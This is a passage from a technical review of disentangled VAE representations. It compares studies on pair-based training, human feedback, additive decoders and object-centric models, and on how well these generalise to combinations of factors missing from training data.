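Träuble and colleagues trained 360 β-VAEs in this way on three correlated versions of Shapes3D. Disentanglement was consistently much better than without pairs, and often perfect, regardless of the correlation's strength. Another 1,020 models, some trained on pairs drawn differently, showed the same trends.

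The pairs achieved this even though, when one of the correlated factors changed, its new value was one that normally occurs with the other factor. In the example, a tall person's feet would change from one large size to another. Small separate changes therefore seem to be enough, even if the data contain hardly any tall people with small feet. These changes get smaller as the correlation gets stronger, and there are none when the correlation is perfect.

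Suitable pairs may also be hard to find. Neighbouring frames in a video of a robot arm may differ in a single movement, but photographs of a child taken a year apart will show changes in both height and foot length. Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to change an attribute such as sex or race and leave everything else the same.

### Human feedback on chosen factors

If two factors are perfectly correlated, someone has to supply examples that break the correlation. Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022), in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, did so with images that stand in for feedback from a person. In one of their datasets, each of the ten MNIST digits always has its own colour, so only 10 of the 100 combinations occur. They reserve one group of latent variables for shape and another for colour, and leave the rest free. The training loss is

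loss = −ELBO + Σ_i [ λ₁ (z_i − z_i′)² + λ₂ R_i − λ₃ R_i′ ]

where i stands for shape or colour, and z_i is the group of latent variables reserved for it. The λ₁ term uses two images that share factor i but differ in other ways, and penalises any difference between their encodings z_i and z_i′. R_i is the error of a classifier that predicts the factor from its own group, and R_i′ is the error of one that predicts it from all the other latent variables. Training therefore makes shape easy to predict from the shape variables and hard to predict from anything else.

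The labels behind R_i are necessary because the matching term has a trivial solution. If the shape variables had the same value for every image, any two images with the same shape would match perfectly, but the variables would contain no information.

Shao and colleagues added 600 feedback images to the 60,000 training images of MNIST, and 1,000 to the 10,000 in each of dSprites and Shapes3D. They fitted linear classifiers on the original biased images and tested them on combinations of shape and colour that those images never contained. Accuracy reached 100% in the best runs and was higher than for β-VAEs or Ada-GVAE. Unlike the classifiers of Shi and colleagues, these did not need retraining on unbiased data, because each received only the latent variables for its own factor. A shape classifier could not use colour as a shortcut if the shape variables contained no information about colour.

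The feedback included combinations that were missing from the original training data. On MNIST, it covered one digit in every colour and every digit in one colour. The feedback and the original images together covered fewer than 30 of the 100 combinations, and the model learned to generate the others too. With three shapes and three colours, as in dSprites, the same scheme would cover at least six of the nine combinations, so success there is weaker evidence that the model generalises.

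Shao and colleagues also assume that each factor, taken alone, has the right distribution in the training data, so only the combinations of factors are biased. They say this is usually fairly easy to ensure, but ensuring it requires knowing the right distribution. The biased rivers violate the assumption because nine in ten turns go right, instead of half.

### When nobody knows which factors are biased

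Someone has to know which factors to work on before labels or human feedback can repair a representation. A labelled sample can help identify them. With 100 images labelled for six factors, one can calculate the correlations between all 15 pairs of factors. A correlation of 0.8 would be obvious, but a weak bias would remain hidden, because the largest of the 15 correlations would typically be about 0.2 by chance even if all the factors were independent. The labels also cover only the factors somebody thought to label, so they would miss subgroups like the brisk walks in Hu and Chen's example.

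Training on pairs looks like the most promising of these remedies for an unknown bias, because nobody has to name the biased factors. Someone still has to ensure that only one factor, or very few, changes within each pair, but this can be possible without knowing how the dataset is biased. For example, a photographer can take two pictures of the same object and move only the lamp in between, even if the choice of objects was badly skewed. Such pairs separate lighting from everything else, but they don't separate two properties of the object that never change independently of each other.

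The Hausdorff penalty and the recombination of latent variables don't require the names of the biased factors either, but they need a judgment about which combinations of factor values are possible. If a dataset includes both children and adults, age and height do not have a factorised support, because no five-year-old is 190 cm tall. The training data cannot show whether a missing combination is impossible or nobody collected it.

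Assuming a factorised support also doesn't help with rare values. If only 1% of rivers bend left, the support can still be factorised, but a VAE may drop the direction of the bend. The pair-based method keeps the β-VAE's objective, so it may have the same problem. Human feedback can help because the term λ₂R_i rewards the model for encoding a chosen factor even if that factor hardly affects the reconstruction. But someone must already suspect that the direction matters and provide labelled examples of left bends.

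## Do the representations work on combinations missing from training?

Labels or suitable pairs of images can sometimes make up for combinations that a dataset lacks. Without them, the result depends on how the model handles a combination it never saw in training, and the views described so far disagree most about this. Suppose every square in the training data is blue, while other shapes come in all colours. If a factorised prior keeps shape and colour separate despite this bias, a disentangled VAE should be able to represent a red square as both red and square. If the representation mixes dependent factors, it may place the red square among other shapes or other colours. As noted earlier, reweighting can't help, because the data contains no red squares to give more weight to.

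Tests on combinations missing from training differ in difficulty. Suppose the objects in a training set have positions between 1 and 10. A model interpolates if it handles position 5 after training on all the others. It extrapolates if it handles positions 11 and 12. It recombines if it handles a square at position 8 after training on squares at positions 1 to 5 and hearts at all ten positions.

### Reconstructions of combinations that almost never occur

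The most favourable evidence comes from Träuble and colleagues, who examined one VAE trained on Shapes3D images in which object size and camera angle were strongly correlated. It was the most disentangled of 180 models, but it still mixed size and angle in two latent variables. They gave it six images with sizes and angles that did not occur together in the training data, such as the smallest object at the largest angle. The model reconstructed these images, and when the researchers changed other latent variables, the decoded images changed as expected.

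They also plotted the two mixed latent variables. Training images with the same object size lay along a line, as did images with the same angle. These lines form a grid when extended past the training data, and the encodings of the new combinations fell at the matching points on the grid. Although the representation was entangled, it had kept enough structure to describe combinations outside its training data.

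Missing combinations are hard to handle when each latent variable mixes several factors, because a new combination can require extrapolation even if each factor's value is within the training range. In the earlier example, height and foot length have a correlation of 0.9, and the latent variables hold their sum and their difference. Someone two standard deviations above average in height and two below in foot length has an average sum, but a difference about nine standard deviations from the mean. The encoder has to produce a value far outside the range it learned, and the decoder has to reconstruct the person's measurements from it.

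Träuble and colleagues describe the probability of the six combinations as numerically zero. By their formula, the most extreme one would come up about once in 12 million draws, so the model may have trained on it a few times at most. They found the same pattern in four other models, trained on data in which the object's colour was correlated with its size or with the camera angle. Each of the five was the most disentangled model in its setting. The evidence is selected images and plots, with no error figures for the other models, so it shows that a VAE can generalise to such combinations but not how often VAEs do.

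### Seventeen methods on larger gaps

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, ran a much broader test, training more than 2,000 models with 17 methods. These included β-VAEs, methods such as Ada-GVAE that use pairs of images, and networks that learn from labels to predict the factors directly. For the β-VAEs and the pair-based methods, they froze the encoder and trained a small neural network on labelled images from the biased training set to predict the factors from the latent variables.

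The training set was about 30% of each dataset. It left out values at regular intervals to test interpolation, and the highest values to test extrapolation. In the recombination test, every training image had at least one factor near the low end of its range. In MPI3D, for example, the robot arm has two movements with 40 positions each. Every training image had at least one movement in its first six positions, and the remaining 34 × 34 pairs of positions, 72% of the dataset, appeared only in the test.

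The score is R² multiplied by 100. It is 100 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. "CNN" is a standard convolutional network trained with labels.

| Dataset and method | Random split | Interpolation | Recombination | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, β-VAE | 99.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| Shapes3D, Ada-GVAE | 99.9 | 91.1 | 99.4 | 37.6 |
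| Shapes3D, CNN | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 48.9 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 78.2 | 64.0 | 0.1 | 18.3 |
| dSprites, Ada-GVAE | 86.6 | 73.4 | −1.4 | 51.2 |
| dSprites, CNN | 82.3 | 83.1 | 33.1 | 57.7 |
| MPI3D, β-VAE | 79.4 | 10.9 | −6.2 | −9.9 |
| MPI3D, Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | 9.5 | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| MPI3D, CNN | 99.8 | 26.3 | 34.7 | 18.3 |

The β-VAE recombined factors almost perfectly on Shapes3D and not at all on the other two datasets. Pairs of images did not help, although they had helped Träuble and colleagues' models separate correlated factors. Labels helped somewhat, but the CNN also lost most of its accuracy on MPI3D. Interpolation scores on MPI3D are low partly because of how interpolation is defined. The withheld values include one of only three background colours, which a model can hardly infer from the other two.

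Some of the difficulty on dSprites comes from symmetry, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. When Schott and colleagues limited rotations to less than 90 degrees, the β-VAE's score on the random split rose to 94.3, but its recombination score was only 4.3. A supervised network called CoordConv, which also receives each pixel's coordinates, scored 99.1 on the same recombination test. The training images therefore contained enough information to solve the task, at least for a network with labels and a suitable design.

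When only one factor was outside its training range, most of the error was in that factor, and the models usually still predicted the others well. Schott and colleagues show that networks trained with labels typically predicted a value for the unfamiliar factor between its true value and its training average. For example, a network trained on horizontal positions 0 to 24 might place an object at position 20 when it is at 30.

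The β-VAE's failures could come from the encoder or from the small network that predicts the factors from its latent variables. Schott and colleagues checked the small network by giving it the true factors as input, and it scored above 99 on every split. It can therefore handle new combinations if the latent variables are correct and disentangled, but the check doesn't cover mixed latent variables. If an encoder extended a slanted grid, as in Träuble and colleagues' example, a network trained only on the seen part of the grid might still make wrong predictions on the rest. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their linear heads on unbiased data, so their results are not directly comparable to Schott and colleagues' results.

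### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could reconstruct drawings missing from training, and varied how many were missing. The researchers divided each of the five factors in dSprites into three parts, which gives 243 blocks of similar drawings, and removed a single block. VAEs, β-VAEs and the related FactorVAE all reconstructed the missing drawings. The researchers then removed every drawing of a square in the right half of the picture, a sixth of the dataset, and all the models failed. The models also failed when large squares were missing, and when squares rotated by more than 90 degrees were missing.

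The degree of disentanglement affected how a model failed, but not whether it failed. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the wrong shape, usually the most similar one seen there in training. Shao and colleagues describe a similar mistake on Shapes3D, where their comparison models mostly got the colour of a new combination right but often drew the shape that had appeared with that colour in training.

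To test the decoder alone, the 2021 study trained one directly on the true factors, without an encoder. The decoder still could not draw squares on the right. This agrees with the spot-drawing experiment in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*.

The researchers also tried a task that forces a model to recombine factors. The model receives two images and an instruction naming one property, and must redraw the first image with that property taken from the second. The loss was between 32 and 50 on the training data. On test images, it was 14 when one block was missing from training, 346 when a whole range of combinations was missing, and 19,139 when the test used positions outside the training range.

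In the 2022 follow-up, Montero and colleagues examined the encoder using the same task, which produces highly disentangled latent variables. The encoder shifted its encodings of squares on the right away from where their shape and position implied, and towards those of combinations from the training set. Two controls ruled out the decoder as the cause. In one, the researchers trained an encoder without a decoder, using labels to teach it to output the true factors. In the other, they trained a whole model on the complete dataset, froze its decoder and retrained the encoder on the restricted data. Both encoders misplaced the missing combinations. Together, the two studies show that the encoder and the decoder can each fail when the other is not at fault.

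### Factors that determine the same pixels

Some missing combinations caused no trouble. Montero and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the two factors affect the same part of the image. Floor colour and wall colour determine separate pixels, so a model can learn each on its own. Shape and position jointly determine whether a pixel is black or white, so the model has to learn how they interact.

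The table gives their results for a Wasserstein autoencoder, which is similar to a VAE but requires only the encodings of all images together, rather than each one, to match the prior. Its disentanglement score was at least 0.94 out of 1 in every row. The losses are squared errors summed over the pixels.

| Missing combination | Same pixels? | Loss in training | Loss on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
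| dSprites, squares on the right | Yes | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D, blue or purple pill shapes | Yes | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| MPI3D, cylinders in half the arm's positions | Yes | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Shapes3D, certain floor colours with certain wall colours | No | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D, cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | No | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The losses mostly support the explanation, but they don't reliably distinguish success from failure. The loss rose more than fivefold in the floor and wall test, which the researchers count as a success, and only about threefold for the cylinders on MPI3D, which they count as a failure. (Another version of the model had a loss of only 6.4 on the missing floors and walls.) The object in MPI3D is small, so drawing a pyramid instead of a cylinder changes few pixels. The researchers therefore also judged the images by eye.

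The location of the gap also matters. In a dataset of circles that vary only in position, a VAE could reconstruct circles in the middle of the picture after training on circles everywhere else, though the loss rose from 116 to 158. When the circles were missing from the top right corner instead, the loss rose from 114 to 4,313. The middle is surrounded by training examples, so the model can interpolate, while the corner has them on only two sides. Reconstruction in the middle was harder when the dataset had two shapes and one of them was missing there. The loss rose from 130 to 268, and the reconstructions were wrong.

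The difficulty is not limited to shape. Schott and colleagues never withheld combinations by shape, and their results also fit this account. Their recombination test on Shapes3D involved the colours of the floor, wall and object and the camera angle. They note that these properties mostly appear at fixed places in the image, so a model can read each one from its own spot. The dSprites test involved the rotation and the horizontal and vertical position of a single figure, which all affect the same pixels, and the MPI3D test involved two movements of the same arm.

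Shape might instead be hard because its values are separate and have no natural order, so Montero and colleagues tried a VAE with discrete as well as continuous latent variables. It also failed to draw squares on the right. A model designed to capture how transformations combine succeeded with floor and wall colours but failed with the shape and colour of an object.

### What an additive decoder can guarantee

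The distinction between separate and shared pixels has a mathematical counterpart. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that add up separate contributions:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_k(z_k)

Each z_j is a block of one or more latent variables, such as the horizontal and vertical position of one object, and each f_j produces an image of that object alone.

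Suppose a red ball and a blue ball move up and down in front of a black background. Let R(a) be the image of the red ball alone at height a, and B(b) the image of the blue ball alone at height b. If the balls never overlap, the full image is R(a) + B(b). In the training data, either ball may be high, but never both at once. Writing the red ball's height first, we have

image(high, high) = image(high, low) + image(low, high) − image(low, low)

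because the extra R(low) and B(low) cancel. All three images on the right occur in training. A learned decoder that also adds two contributions obeys the same equation. If it reproduces those three images, with one latent variable for each ball, it must also produce the correct image of both balls high, even though it never trained on one.

The argument requires each latent variable to represent only one ball. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that it will, up to relabelling and rescaling, if an additive model reconstructs the training images perfectly and some further conditions hold. The true image must itself be a sum, and must depend on the factors nonlinearly enough. If it depended on them linearly, a model whose latent variables mixed the balls could reconstruct everything just as well. The combinations in the training data must also form one connected region, because otherwise a latent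 variable could represent the red ball in one region and the blue ball in another.

The factors don't have to be independent, and some combinations may be missing. This is a weaker requirement than a factorised support, because an additive decoder can fill in a missing combination, even one that is impossible in the real world.

Many ordinary images are not the sum of separate images of their objects. If the red ball passes in front of the blue one, the overlapping pixels are red, but adding the two balls' images would make them magenta. The assumption also fails when one object casts a shadow on another. Two identical balls cause a different problem: swapping them leaves the image unchanged, so the image doesn't determine which latent values are correct.

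Factors of a single object usually break the assumption as well. In dSprites, the equation would make a square on the right equal to a square on the left, plus a heart on the right, minus a heart on the left. The result has a heart on the right and leftover pieces of both shapes on the left. A decoder that adds one image for shape and another for position therefore can't even reproduce the training data. Shape and position could share a block, but the theorem doesn't cover new combinations within a block. So it applies to floor and wall colours, which affect separate pixels, but not to the squares that Montero and colleagues removed.

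Lachapelle and colleagues tested the two-ball example with training images in which the balls were never both in the upper half. They compared additive and ordinary decoders over ten random starts each. Their score, out of 100, is based on the correlation between the true heights and the latent variables. On images like the training set, the average score was 91.5 for the additive decoder and 70.6 for the ordinary one, though both reconstructed these images well. On images with both balls in the upper half, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and the ordinary one 73.7, and the additive decoder's reconstructions were also significantly better.

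These models were plain autoencoders, and the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction. A VAE usually reconstructs imperfectly, so the guarantee holds at best approximately for a VAE with an additive decoder. The standard VAE decoder, which can combine its latent variables in any way, has no such guarantee. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that disentanglement on the training data does not by itself determine what a decoder does outside that data.

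### Models that separate an object from its background

Slot Attention divides an image among several groups of latent variables, called slots. It decodes each slot separately and uses masks to determine which slot supplies each pixel. The decoder is nearly additive, but not strictly so, because the masks depend on one another. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested Slot Attention on combinations of properties within one object, which the theorem does not cover.

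On Shapes3D with half of the colours missing for the pill shape, Slot Attention had a loss of 9.8 on the missing images, compared with 180.3 for a Wasserstein autoencoder. The paper treats images with a loss below 20 as practically indistinguishable from the originals. The earlier models failed on this combination, so sharing pixels does not make recombination impossible.

Slot Attention did less well on dSprites when half of the heart's rotations were missing from training. It seemed to identify the shape and the angle but drew the heart badly. The loss was only 3.1, and the researchers generally treat dSprites images with a loss below 10 as indistinguishable from the originals, so the loss again did not reflect a visible error. They suspected that a heart at a new angle contains local details that never appear in the training data, such as the dip at the top pointing in a new direction.

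To test this, they made a dataset of the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares. The shapes all have straight edges and right angles, so a new rotation of one shape has the same local details as other shapes at that angle. They removed half of the rotations for four shapes and trained a simplified model with a single slot for the figure. Its loss was 2.2 on the missing rotations, compared with 10.6 for the Wasserstein autoencoder. It could also draw shapes that were missing from training entirely, with a loss of 2.6 when three were missing and 6.4 when six were.

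Its latent variables were less useful. No linear classifier could use them to distinguish the shapes. A nonlinear classifier identified 97.7% of shapes on familiar combinations but only 49.9% on the missing ones, where predictions of rotation were also much worse. The model could therefore redraw an unfamiliar combination without representing its factors in a form that a predictor trained on familiar combinations could use. This is a failure if the goal is to learn representations rather than to reconstruct images. Each result comes from a single training run, though Montero and colleagues report that preliminary runs differed little.

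### How far the results can be reconciled

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in which combinations they removed from training. On Shapes3D, the camera angle is visible in the walls and floor, so a model can infer it without using the object. This may explain why Träuble and colleagues' model handled unusual pairs of angle and size, and it makes their result compatible with the high recombination scores that Schott and colleagues report for the same dataset. Similarly, the digit and the photograph in Shi and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR images are in separate parts of the image, and autoencoders kept information about both.

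The results also differ partly because the studies measured different things. In the favourable 2016 result from Higgins and colleagues, the classifier only had to name the factor that differed between two drawings. If an encoder mistakes every square on the right for an ellipse, moving a square around on the right still changes only the latent variables for position, so the encoder would pass this test despite getting the shape wrong.

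The studies also disagree about whether disentanglement helps. Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and performance across β-VAEs and three methods that train on pairs of images, although its strength varied by dataset and split. They report that an earlier study by Andrea Dittadi and colleagues of how disentangled representations transfer to more realistic settings also found a slight relation when one factor went beyond its training range. Montero and colleagues found no relation in 2021.

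The correlation may partly result from how disentanglement was measured. Schott and colleagues calculated it on the encodings of test images as well as training images. Misplacing new combinations will probably lower an encoder's disentanglement score, and it will also make the predictions worse. The correlation therefore doesn't show that disentanglement on the training data, which is all one can measure when the bias is unknown, leads to good predictions on new combinations.

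One disagreement remains even between results on the same dataset. Träuble and colleagues' best models encoded unseen combinations of an object's colour and size in a way that extended the existing pattern. The highly disentangled models in Montero and colleagues' 2022 study misplaced unseen combinations of an object's colour and shape. The shared-pixels explanation predicts failure in both cases, because both pairs of factors affect the same pixels, so it doesn't account for the first result.

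Models may extend a pattern more easily across sizes, which vary gradually, than across separate shapes. The gaps in the training data also differed. Träuble and colleagues made combinations gradually rarer, so each size still occurred with a range of colours, while Montero and colleagues removed half of the colours for one shape. Alternatively, the successful models may be unusual, since each was the most disentangled of many.
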